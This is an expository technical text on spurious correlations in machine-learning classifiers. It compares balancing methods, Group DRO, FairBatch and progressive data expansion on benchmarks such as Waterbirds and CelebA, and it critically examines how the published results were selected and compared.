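Memorisation may not be the only reason large margins favour spurious features. *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* studies a linear task in which the real feature determines the label perfectly, so a model doesn't need the spurious one. The preference for a large margin still leads the model to depend more on the spurious feature, even when the model isn't large relative to the data. A smaller model would therefore not always help.

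### The weak-regularisation test

If weights need regularisation to have an effect, group oversampling should suffer more than group subsampling when regularisation is weak. Idrissi and colleagues tested this on the four standard benchmarks. They first chose the best runs from all their runs, then only from those with the lowest weight decay they tried (0.0001) and no early stopping. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the benchmarks.

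| Training method | Free choice | Weak regularisation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5 | 64.1 | 9.4 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 61.1 | 8.5 |
| Class oversampling | 76.2 | 69.7 | 6.5 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 77.3 | 1.5 |
| Group oversampling | 78.4 | 66.4 | 12.0 |

Group subsampling and group oversampling perform almost equally at first, but without regularisation subsampling is eleven points ahead. Oversampling's advantage over ordinary training also shrinks, from 4.9 points to 2.3. Both results fit the maximum-margin argument.

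Other rows fit less well. Ordinary training uses no weights and still drops by 9.4 points, so much of the 12-point drop may be unrelated to balancing. Part of it must come from no longer being able to pick the best epoch. Class oversampling should also approach ordinary training, but its lead over ordinary training grows. However, the text models trained for only seven epochs, so they may have been far from the limit the theory describes.

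The best settings on Waterbirds follow a similar pattern. The best group-oversampling runs stopped after 3 of 360 epochs and used a weight decay of 1, the strongest available. The best group-subsampling runs lasted 175 epochs on average with a weight decay of 0.01. An epoch is much shorter after subsampling, but these runs still made about 39,000 draws, compared with about 14,000 for oversampling.

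### Does early stopping amount to subsampling?

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that oversampling with early stopping works because it resembles subsampling. In a short run, the model sees all the minority examples many times but only some of the majority examples. Each draw from a group of N examples misses a given one with probability 1 − 1/N, and k draws all miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^k. The expected number of distinct examples seen is therefore

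N(1 − (1 − 1/N)^k)

They calculate that their best CelebA model, which they say stops after three epochs, sees only 44% of the majority examples. That figure doesn't seem to follow. With four equally sampled groups, an epoch of 162,770 draws includes about 40,700 from the 71,629 non-blond women. By the formula, the model has seen 43% of these women after one epoch and 82% after three. For all non-blond people together, the formula gives 44% after one epoch, so the published figure probably leaves out the other two. The paper's list of best settings gives an average stopping point of 6.2 epochs, by which time the model has seen 97% of the non-blond women.

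After three epochs of oversampling on Waterbirds, the model has seen about 2,250 of the 3,498 landbirds on land, while subsampling keeps only 56. Early-stopped oversampling therefore resembles only a very mild form of subsampling. The maximum-margin argument suggests a better explanation for why early stopping helps, which is that training ends before the parameters grow large enough to cancel the effect of the example weights.

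### The collapse under class balancing

LaBonte and colleagues studied how class balancing performs without early stopping. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, a pretrained image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments, until the training loss was close to zero. On CelebA this took about three times as many steps as usual.

With class oversampling or loss weighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during training and ended no better than without class balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the models overfit the minority group within the smaller class, which on CelebA is the 1,387 blond men. Class oversampling draws each of them about 67 times over 20 epochs, 5.7 times as often as each non-blond person.

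However, repetition can't be the whole explanation, because class subsampling helped on CelebA even though it shows each blond man just as often per training step. Subsampling also cuts the number of non-blond people the model has to fit at the same time from 138,503 to 24,267. According to the memorisation argument, this makes it easier to rely on hair colour. Subsampled runs may also have been shorter.

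The collapse is avoidable. Idrissi and colleagues reached 82.9% worst-group accuracy on CelebA with class oversampling, compared with 74.1% for the best class-balancing method in LaBonte and colleagues' study. Idrissi and colleagues used a different network, and they used group labels to tune the settings and choose when to stop training. LaBonte and colleagues object that people who balance by class usually do so because they have no group labels, so they may be unable to tune this way.

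### When class subsampling hurts

Class subsampling was the best of these methods on CelebA but the worst on Waterbirds. The reason is where the small groups are.

In CelebA, the only very small group is blond men. They belong to the smaller class, so subsampling keeps all of them, and their share of the data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. The larger class contains similar numbers of men and women, so subsampling can remove most of its images without eliminating either group.

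The larger class in Waterbirds also contains a small group, the 184 landbirds on water. Cutting the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 to match the number of waterbirds leaves about 56 of these, so the model has far fewer examples of landbirds on water to learn from. The minority groups still make up 5% of the data, but the number of minority images falls from 240 to about 112.

Idrissi and colleagues advise against class subsampling because it did worse than ordinary training on average. LaBonte and colleagues more specifically advise against it when the larger class contains a small minority group. Without group labels, though, it may be hard to know whether such a group exists.

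### Mixture balancing

LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise between class subsampling and class oversampling, which they call mixture balancing:

1. Choose a class ratio between 1:1 and the ratio in the original data.
2. Discard random examples from the larger class until the data have that ratio.
3. Train on the remaining data, drawing the smaller class more often so that batches contain both classes equally on average.

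A 1:1 ratio is the same as subsampling, and the original ratio is the same as oversampling. On Waterbirds, a 2:1 ratio keeps 2,226 landbirds, including about 111 on water. That is twice as many as plain class subsampling keeps. Training then draws each waterbird twice as often as each landbird.

This ratio gave the best result on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% averaged over three runs. A ratio of 3:1 was best on CivilComments, at 77.6%. On CelebA, mixture balancing reduced the collapse, but plain subsampling still worked better.

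Discarding data and drawing balanced batches both seem to matter. LaBonte and colleagues kept all the data and changed only the sampling rates, so that batches had a class ratio such as 2:1. This did worse than mixture balancing, and they attribute the difference to the class imbalance that remained in the batches.

Choosing the ratio requires a validation set, but not necessarily one with group labels. On all three datasets, selecting by worst-class accuracy led to the same choices as selecting by worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, selecting by another score that needs no group labels led to plain oversampling, which reached 79.9%. Mixture balancing improves on oversampling there by only 1.2 points, so its larger benefit may be protection against the collapse on other datasets.

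### Larger models don't always do worse

The 2020 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that anyone who balances with weights should use a small model. But LaBonte and colleagues tested pretrained networks with between 3.4 million and about 100 million parameters, and found that larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy when trained with a suitable form of class balancing. The gain was up to 12 points among models that fit all their training data, and up to 40 points among those that didn't. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, increasing the model's size made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy.

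As models grew, accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA kept improving well past the size at which they could fit every training image, while accuracy on CivilComments fell slightly. BERT did not fit MultiNLI completely at any size tested. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the spurious feature may be less informative, relative to the real one, in the datasets where size kept helping, but they leave the question open. Pretraining could produce this effect, since a network that already recognises birds well has fewer difficult images to memorise.

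Differences between groups remained even after class balancing. On all four benchmarks, LaBonte and colleagues measured how much the networks' internal features varied within each group along the direction of greatest variation. Within a class, the minority group's features almost always varied more than the majority group's, and the class with the largest difference usually also had the largest accuracy gap. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a minority group can be harder to classify for reasons other than its share of the batch.

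### Batch size and learning rate

Batch size matters as well as composition. Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026) found in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* that small batches and large learning rates (step sizes) themselves make a model less reliant on spurious features. They proved this for linear models and reported the same effect in deep networks on several benchmarks. Gradient descent on the whole dataset didn't reduce this reliance and sometimes increased it.

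This effect is called implicit regularisation, because stochastic gradient descent behaves as if the loss contained an extra penalty. The introductory text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes it as roughly a penalty on large gradients in each mini-batch. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) derive an effect proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. By their formula, reducing the batch from 128 to 8 strengthens the effect as much as raising the learning rate 16-fold. However, their result concerns inputs that are irrelevant to the target, whereas a spurious attribute does predict the label in the training data.

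*Deep Learning for Physicists* gives an intuitive explanation using photographs of huskies in snow. Some batches contain no husky in snow, and steps on those batches don't reinforce the link between snow and dogs. If the steps are large enough, they can undo that link. This explanation works for a rare spurious feature, but it can't explain much on Waterbirds, where the background agrees with the label in 95% of images and nearly every batch reinforces the link between them.

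*The Silent Helper* reports that small batches improve worst-group accuracy because the model relies less on spurious features, not just because it generalises better overall. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work as Intended?* shows that regularisation methods meant to suppress spurious features sometimes suppress the real ones too.

The best batch size probably depends on the balancing method. Small batches strengthen implicit regularisation, but they also make loss weighting much noisier when a group is rare, which could outweigh the benefit. The settings Idrissi and colleagues selected don't all favour strong implicit regularisation. Their best group-oversampling runs on Waterbirds used batches of only 2, but also the lowest learning rate, which weakens the effect. Anyone comparing balancing methods should therefore tune the batch size and learning rate for each one,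 because otherwise a difference in results may come from implicit regularisation rather than the balancing.

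## Measured gains and the part played by validation labels

Idrissi and colleagues ran the most careful early comparison of balancing methods. They tested seven training methods on the four standard benchmarks, using a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. For each pairing of method and benchmark, they drew 50 random combinations of settings such as learning rate, weight decay and batch size. They ran each combination five times, for 7,000 training runs in all. For each method they picked the settings and stopping epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set (labelled examples kept out of training), then measured accuracy on the test set.

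Two of the seven methods go beyond simple balancing. Group DRO keeps shifting weight to the groups with the highest loss. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model briefly, then trains a second with the examples the first got wrong repeated many times, so its training needs no group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test sets.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
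|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| JTT | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Class oversampling | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Group oversampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

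Group subsampling gains an average of 5.3 points over ordinary training, with 10.5 on CivilComments and only 1.3 on MultiNLI. Class oversampling, which needs no group labels for training, gets about half of that average gain. Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. Without that dataset, group subsampling averages 82.2, while Group DRO and group oversampling both average 81.3. In a significance test by Idrissi and colleagues, the only clear difference among the three methods that train with group labels was on MultiNLI.

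The gains are small partly because ordinary training does well here. It reaches 85.5% on Waterbirds, where Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% with standard settings. Fifty attempts at tuning help ordinary training more than they help balancing. On Waterbirds, its five best settings ranged from 79.4% to 85.6%, while group subsampling's ranged from 87.9% to 89.1%. Comparing the fifth-best settings instead of the best would raise the benefit of group subsampling from 3.6 points to 8.5.

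### Why balancing falls behind on MultiNLI

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too strong a correction for MultiNLI. Few of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Balancing removes the correlation completely, but subsampling all six groups to the size of the smallest keeps only 9,126 of 206,175 pairs, or 4.4%. Idrissi and colleagues argue that oversampling has a similar effect if training stops early. Group DRO, by contrast, can learn milder group weights.

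*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) supports the point about lost data. It compares random training subsets with group-balanced ones, presumably of the same size. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 32.5% with random subsets and 62.3% with balanced ones, while average accuracy was 69.4% with both. Balancing therefore helps a great deal on MultiNLI when data are scarce, but 62.3% is still below the worst-group accuracy that ordinary training achieves with the full dataset.

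The argument works less well for oversampling. The best group-oversampling runs on MultiNLI stopped after two epochs. By the formula for distinct examples, they had then sampled about 126,000 different pairs without a negation word, two thirds of the total. That is far more than subsampling keeps, yet the two methods score within a point of each other, so lost data can't be the whole explanation. Idrissi and colleagues' only other evidence is a sentence pair that Group DRO classified correctly and both balancing methods got wrong, and they say they cherry-picked it.

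The gap may also be smaller than 8.4 points. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* lists 76.0% for Group DRO on MultiNLI and 72.3% for a resampling baseline, both copied from the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. The paper describes this baseline as a remedy for class imbalance. But MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, so resampling that raises worst-group accuracy from 66.8% to 72.3% must be balancing something else, most likely the groups.

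### Choosing a model without group labels

All the scores in the table above depend on group labels, even those for ordinary training, because Idrissi and colleagues used them to choose the settings and the stopping epoch. They then repeated the choice using average validation accuracy, which does not need group labels. Subtracting the drops in accuracy they report gives the following worst-group accuracies, averaged over the four benchmarks.

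| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
| JTT | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 |
| Class oversampling | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
| Group oversampling | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 |

CelebA shows why average accuracy is a poor guide. Its validation set has 19,867 images, of which 182 show blond men. A model that misclassified all 182 would lose only 0.9 points of average accuracy, and it could easily make up for that by using gender to improve slightly on the other images.

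Ordinary training with validation labels (73.5) beats group subsampling without them (68.4), so for someone who can label the spurious attribute in either the training set or the validation set, but not both, the validation set is the better choice. It is also usually smaller, though not always by much. MultiNLI has 82,462 validation pairs, 40% as many as its training set.

Group subsampling loses least, probably because it depends less on early stopping. When average accuracy guides model selection, group oversampling falls below class oversampling, although it uses more information. Selecting this way is a little artificial for the group methods, since anyone with group labels for training can hold some back for validation. The losses for JTT and class balancing matter more in practice, because people use these methods when they have no group labels.

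Worst-class accuracy is another option that doesn't require group labels, and it worked well for LaBonte and colleagues. But they were choosing between a few class ratios, which is easier than choosing between 50 combinations of settings and every possible stopping point.

### Methods that claim to need no group labels

Many methods need no group labels for training but do need them for model selection. Ye and colleagues also make this criticism of the field in general. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, JTT is 0.6 points better than ordinary training with validation labels but 3.5 points worse without them.

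*SAGE* reports an even larger loss on CelebA, using figures from a 2022 paper by Asgari and colleagues. JTT falls from 81.1% to 40.6% without validation labels. Learning from Failure, which trains a deliberately biased network to find the examples that a second network should focus on, falls from 77.2% to 24.4%. Ordinary training scores 44.6% in the same table, so both methods do worse than no remedy at all. (The table gives JTT an average accuracy of 88.0% in both cases. Two differently chosen models are unlikely to match so exactly, so one of the figures is probably a copying error.)

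Papers also disagree about which methods use validation labels. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists JTT's 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA as results without validation labels. *SAGE* lists the same two scores as results with them, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* also puts JTT among the methods that use them. The mistake in *Let Samples Speak* makes a competitor to its own method look better, but it could mislead someone who has no group labels and is deciding whether to use JTT.

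A validation set can help even without group labels. In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so 599 of its 1,199 images have a misleading background, compared with 5% of the training images. Average accuracy on this validation set therefore penalises a model that relies on the background. Validation data drawn from the same distribution as the training data would not provide this help.

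This matters most for methods that train on validation data. Li, Liu and colleagues use the validation set to learn a transformation that removes spurious features, and *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses half of it to calibrate the model. On Waterbirds, such methods learn from data in which the spurious correlation is already broken, so comparing them with methods that use only the training set isn't quite fair, whether or not either uses group labels.

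### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use the same networks as Idrissi and colleagues, ResNet-50 and BERT, but tune them differently and copy many baseline scores from older papers. *SAGE* takes its Waterbirds and CelebA baselines from the papers that introduced each method. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* reruns baselines only where it found no published score, on a skin-lesion dataset and a version of MNIST (handwritten digits), and gives them the same tuning budget as its own method. Li, Liu and colleagues' JTT scores match those in *SAGE* to the decimal, so they are probably copied too.

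*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* introduces SCER, which penalises a network for separating images by the spurious attribute. The paper copies most of its baselines from Yang and colleagues and selects its own models by worst-group accuracy, computed with group labels.

The choice of source makes a large difference, as the worst-group accuracies for ordinary training and Group DRO show.

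| Comparison | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 87.1 | 79.7 | 86.9 |
| *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* | 69.1 | 78.6 | 62.6 | 89.0 |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | 72.6 | 91.4 | 47.2 | 88.9 |
| *SAGE* | 73.2 | 89.9 | 44.6 | 88.9 |

Group DRO's gain over ordinary training on CelebA is 7 points in the first row and 44 in the last. Group DRO scores about the same in every row, so nearly all of the difference comes from ordinary training's scores. Idrissi and colleagues tuned ordinary training with validation labels, while the scores of 47.2% and 44.6% are for ordinary training without them. Both baselines are legitimate. Comparing with the low one measures the gain from a whole procedure, including its validation labels, while comparing with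 the high one measures what the training method adds for someone who has those labels anyway.

Group DRO's score on Waterbirds varies by 13 points, which affects how large SCER's lead appears. With the baselines from Yang and colleagues, SCER beats Group DRO by 12.6 points (91.2% against 78.6%). The SCER paper also compares SCER with an early-stopped version of Group DRO, using another study's experimental setup, and there the lead is 1.0 point (91.7% against 90.7%).

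Rerunning a baseline can go wrong too. *SAGE* copies a score of 88.3% on CelebA for Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer on group-balanced validation data, but its own rerun reached 62.8%. *SAGE* attributes part of the gap to using a single random subset of the validation images, whereas the original method averages over several and adds regularisation.

Li, Liu and colleagues report that their method, which uses no group labels, averages 82.01% worst-group accuracy over the four benchmarks, just above Group DRO's 81.98%. Group DRO is ahead on three of the four, but the new method's lead on CivilComments, 79.5% to 69.9%, brings the averages level. Scores on this dataset are sensitive to how the comments are grouped. In the SCER paper's tables, Group DRO scores 70.6% with eight separate identities and 80.4% with four groups, though the training setups also differ.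 Li, Liu and colleagues say they use the *WILDS* version, but such a large lead on this dataset needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### The cost in average accuracy

Idrissi and colleagues report only worst-group accuracy, so their comparison can't show how balancing affects average accuracy. The SCER paper copies figures for both measures from Yang and colleagues. Resampling lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 92.0% on CelebA, from 85.4% to 82.2% on CivilComments and from 80.9% to 77.2% on MultiNLI, while worst-group accuracy rose by 24.8, 9.6 and 5.5 points. Group DRO lowered average accuracy about as much as resampling on the first two datasets and did not lower it on MultiNLI.

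Methods without group labels can cost more. Li, Liu and colleagues' method lowers average accuracy on CelebA from 95.6% to 88.7%.

Papers disagree even on whether Group DRO raises or lowers average accuracy on Waterbirds. Li, Liu and colleagues report a drop from 97.3% to 93.5%, while the SCER paper reports a rise from 84.1% to 88.8%, probably because they compute different averages. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their shares of the training set, which gives a model that relies on the background a higher average. The same model does worse on a plain average over the test set, because half the test images have a misleading background.

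Whether a three-point loss is acceptable depends on where the model will be used. Ye and colleagues point out that context such as a grass field can be useful evidence that an animal is a cow, and they question whether worst-group accuracy should be the objective.

### What the benchmarks can show

Small differences between methods mean little on these datasets. The Waterbirds test set has 642 images of waterbirds on land. At 88% accuracy, the standard error from sampling alone is 1.3 points on those images and 2.8 points on the 133 in the validation set. Wrong labels would add further error. If seven of the 642 test images were mislabelled, a perfect classifier would score below 99%.

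Method rankings also change between benchmarks. Bell and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds called Citybirds, with urban and rural backgrounds. By their measure, the spurious correlation makes both tasks equally hard. Yet the best method on Waterbirds was LISA, which blends pairs of training images, and the best on Citybirds was loss weighting. They also expected methods to rank similarly on benchmarks of similar difficulty. The rankings on MultiNLI did not fit this pattern, so Group DRO's large lead there may not predict much about its performance on other datasets.

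Idrissi and colleagues end by asking whether the benchmarks represent a real problem. Group subsampling reached 89.1% on Waterbirds with only 224 images, which suggests to them that either the tasks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the remaining data. Pretraining must help, since 224 images are far too few to teach a network from scratch what birds look like.

ColorMNIST shows better when balancing stops working, because its designers can set the strength of the spurious correlation. The task is to tell zeros and fours from fives and nines, and the spurious attribute is the digit's colour, red or green. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* ran all the methods on it instead of copying scores. The column headings give the strength of the correlation between colour and label in training, and the last column is for a training set with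 one group missing.

| Worst-group accuracy | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | Group missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images in the smallest group | 3,002 | 1,469 | 731 | 138 | 0 |
| Ordinary training | 30.9 | 7.8 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| Resampling | 72.2 | 70.8 | 70.7 | 45.4 | 16.3 |
| Group DRO | 73.1 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 38.7 | 44.1 |
| SCER | 73.6 | 73.0 | 72.8 | 56.0 | 59.6 |

The dataset has 25% deliberate label noise, so even a model that recognises every digit should score about 75%. Up to a correlation of 95%, all three methods score close to that. They differ clearly only when the smallest group is tiny or absent. At a correlation of 99%, resampling loses 25 points, and its standard deviation across runs is 10 points.

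Another limit of these datasets is that each has a single known kind of spurious attribute and only a handful of groups. A model with high worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds has stopped relying on the background, but it may still rely on something that nobody labelled. Ye and colleagues warn that suppressing one spurious correlation can lead a model to depend on another. They give the example of chest X-rays, where hospital tags, stripes and medical devices might each correlate with the diagnosis. Worst-group accuracy can't detect this failure because it only compares the groups that someone defined.

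## Sampling rates that change during training

Group balancing gives every group the same share of each batch, however easy or hard the group is. If a network already recognises waterbirds on water, a quarter of every batch still goes to images it has little left to learn from. Equal shares can also put too much emphasis on the rarest group. This apparently happened when Sagawa and colleagues tried group oversampling on MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary training (64.8% against 66.4%).

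An adaptive sampler measures how well the model is doing on each group and changes the shares as training goes on.

### The Group DRO objective

Group DRO looks for the model whose worst group has the lowest possible loss:

min over w of max over g of Lg(w)

As before, w stands for the model's parameters and Lg for the mean loss on group g. The largest group loss is also the highest weighted average that any choice of weights can produce, so the objective is the same as

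min over w of max over q of Σ qg Lg(w)

where the weights qg are at least 0 and add up to 1. Training becomes a contest in which the weights move towards the groups with high losses while the model reduces the weighted loss.

The simplest method would be to train only on the worst group at each step, which is how *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, first sketches the idea. But Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings, so they move the weights gradually. The new weights maximise Σ qg Lg minus a penalty for moving away from the old weights, (1/ηq) Σ qg ln(qg/qg,old), where ηq is a step size. Setting the derivatives equal, so that no shift of weight between groups would help, gives

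qg ← qg · exp(ηq Lg), divided by the sum of these products over all groups

The model then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss:

w ← w − η Σ qg ∇Lg

Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), suitable weights exist that can stay fixed from the start of training, although finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. For other losses, such weights may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, a compromise solution has a worst loss of 0.6, but minimising the weighted average with any fixed weights leads to a solution that gives one of the points a loss of 1.0.

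### Two updates by hand

Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with equal weights, ηq is 0.5, and the losses are as follows. (All the losses are invented.)

| Group | Starting weight | First loss | Weight after one update | Second loss | Weight after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.250 | 0.2 | 0.182 | 0.3 | 0.141 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.250 | 0.9 | 0.259 | 0.8 | 0.257 |
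| Waterbirds on land | 0.250 | 1.6 | 0.367 | 1.2 | 0.446 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.250 | 0.3 | 0.192 | 0.4 | 0.156 |

For waterbirds on land, the first update multiplies the weight of 0.25 by exp(0.5 × 1.6), which gives 0.556. Dividing by the sum of the four groups' products, 1.515, gives a new weight of 0.367. The model then takes a step with the new weights, which lowers the loss on waterbirds on land to 1.2 and slightly raises the loss on the two easy groups. The second update multiplies 0.367 by exp(0.5 × 1.2), and dividing by the new sum of 1.501 gives 0.446.

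Landbirds on water lose a little weight in the second update even though they have the second-highest loss. A group gains weight only if its factor is above the weighted average of all the factors, and theirs is 1.492, slightly below the average of 1.501.

The weights depend on all the losses so far. After two updates, the losses add up to 2.8 for waterbirds on land and 0.5 for landbirds on land. The difference is 2.3, so the ratio of their weights is exp(0.5 × 2.3), or 3.2. If the gap between the two groups' losses persists, this ratio grows exponentially.

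The published algorithm is cheaper because it looks at only one group per step:

1. Pick a group uniformly at random, and one example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(ηq × the example's loss), then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Multiply the example's gradient by its group's weight and update the model.

A single step can move the group weights the wrong way. For example, drawing a landbird on land with a loss of 0.2 raises that group's weight from 0.250 to 0.269, although it is the easiest group. The hard groups gain weight only over many draws. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, with a bound that grows with the number of groups. They have no such guarantee for deep networks. The running time is within 5% of that of ordinary training.

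### Sampling probabilities or loss weights

The weights can determine either which images enter the batch or how much each image counts. There are three ways to apply the final weights from the example, and all give the model step the same expected direction.

| Group | Images in a batch of 128, if the weights set the sampling | Loss weight in group-balanced batches | Loss weight in random batches |
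|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 18 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Landbirds on water | 33 | 1.03 | 6.7 |
| Waterbirds on land | 57 | 1.78 | 38 |
| Waterbirds on water | 20 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The published algorithm is the same as the middle option, apart from a constant factor. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) notes that picking groups uniformly takes more samples than necessary. Sampling by weight fills more of the batch with hard groups, but easy groups then rarely appear and their loss estimates go out of date. Random batches work badly with a weight of 38, for the same reasons that ordinary loss weighting is noisy.

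Averaging the losses within each group in a batch before applying the weights also introduces an error, because an example's weight then depends on how many members of its group are in the batch. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) avoids this by weighting each example's loss directly.

### Why Group DRO needs strong regularisation

Memorisation makes Group DRO less effective, much as it does fixed weights. When Sagawa and colleagues trained their networks until they fitted almost every image in CelebA, Group DRO and ordinary training both reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. On Waterbirds, Group DRO reached 76.9% and ordinary training 60.0%, although Sagawa and colleagues say that Group DRO brought no improvement.

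They then raised the weight decay on Waterbirds from 0.0001 to 1, which stopped the network from fitting every training image. Ordinary training then classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. Worst-group test accuracy was 21.3% for ordinary training and 84.6% for Group DRO. Stopping after one epoch also worked. For BERT on MultiNLI, stronger weight decay didn't help, but stopping after three epochs did.

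Even with strong weight decay, training loss is a poor guide to test performance for small groups. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, waterbirds on land, and 1.0 point lower for the largest, landbirds on land. Group DRO would therefore reduce the weight on waterbirds on land too early, once the network had partly memorised them. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, the best value in their Waterbirds runs, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C = 4, the network did worse on the larger groups.

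### FairBatch

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FairBatch*, change the make-up of the batches and leave the loss alone. They want a classifier to treat people alike across a sensitive attribute such as gender. One of their criteria is equalised odds, which requires the same error rates for every value of the attribute among people with the same label. The procedure has an inner loop of ordinary training and an outer loop that adjusts the sampling:

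1. Train for an epoch, at first with every group at its natural share.
2. Compute the mean training loss of each group.
3. For each label, find the gap in loss between the two attribute values.
4. Take the label with the larger gap and move a fixed share α from its low-loss group to its high-loss group. Leave the other label's groups as they are.

(One sentence in the paper states the direction of the last step the wrong way round, but the formula and pseudocode are right.)

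With the first losses from the example above, the gap is 1.3 for waterbirds and 0.7 for landbirds. If α is 0.01, waterbirds on land rise from 1.2% to 2.2% of the batch, and waterbirds on water fall from 22.0% to 21.0%. Waterbirds overall stay at 23%, as they do under joint balancing. Waterbirds on land would take 16 epochs to reach their jointly balanced share of 17%, but the sampler may settle at a different share because it is designed to equalize losses rather than produce independence. The losses can also be equal but high, whereas Group DRO is designed to minimize the highest loss.

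Roh and colleagues prove that the sampling share gets within α of its best value for a single gap, under mild conditions on the losses. They have no proof for several gaps at once.

Most of their tests use logistic regression with gender as the sensitive attribute, over ten random seeds. For equal opportunity, which is equalised odds for the positive label only, they measure how far either gender's rate of correct positive predictions is from the overall rate. On COMPAS, a set of 5,278 criminal records for predicting reoffending, FairBatch reduced this disparity from 0.239 to 0.022 and left accuracy at 68.1%. On AdultCensus, with 43,131 people, the disparity fell from 0.054 to 0.011 and accuracy fell by 0.1 points. Adapting the shares clearly helped on AdultCensus, where a fixed reweighting method by Kamiran and Calders, which uses the joint-balancing formula, raised the disparity to 0.134.

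The gains were smaller when Roh and colleagues fine-tuned deep networks on photographs of faces, with race as the sensitive attribute. For a ResNet-18 that predicts age, the disparity in equalised odds fell from 0.311 to 0.220 with FairBatch and to 0.139 with subsampling. But when the task was to predict gender, subsampling cut accuracy from 89.3% to 59.2%, while accuracy with FairBatch was 89.4%.

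These tests don't report worst-group accuracy. Logistic regression also usually can't memorise its training set, but a large network can. If it does, the training losses that FairBatch relies on would all approach zero, as they do in Group DRO.

### Progressive data expansion

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, balance the data only at the start. Their argument comes from a simplified two-layer network in which each feature grows faster the more the network has already learned of it, so a small early lead becomes a large one. Let c be the strength of the real feature, s the strength of the spurious one, and a the share of examples in which the spurious feature points to the right label. The network learns the spurious feature first if

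c³ < s³(2a − 1)

On Waterbirds, where a = 0.95, the spurious feature needs to be only 4% stronger than the real one. In balanced data, a is 0.5 and the right-hand side is zero, so the condition never holds.

Their method, progressive data expansion (PDE), works as follows:

1. Subsample every group to the size of the smallest, and train on this subset for a set number of epochs.
2. Lower the learning rate. Every few epochs, add a few random examples, spread as evenly across the groups as the remaining data allow.
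3. Keep the version of the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

Deng and colleagues tested PDE on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments against their own runs of Group DRO and subsampling.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling only | 86.9 | 86.1 | 64.7 |
| Group DRO | 86.7 | 86.3 | 69.4 |
| PDE after the balanced stage | 86.0 | 87.8 | 67.7 |
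| PDE after adding data | 90.3 | 91.0 | 71.5 |

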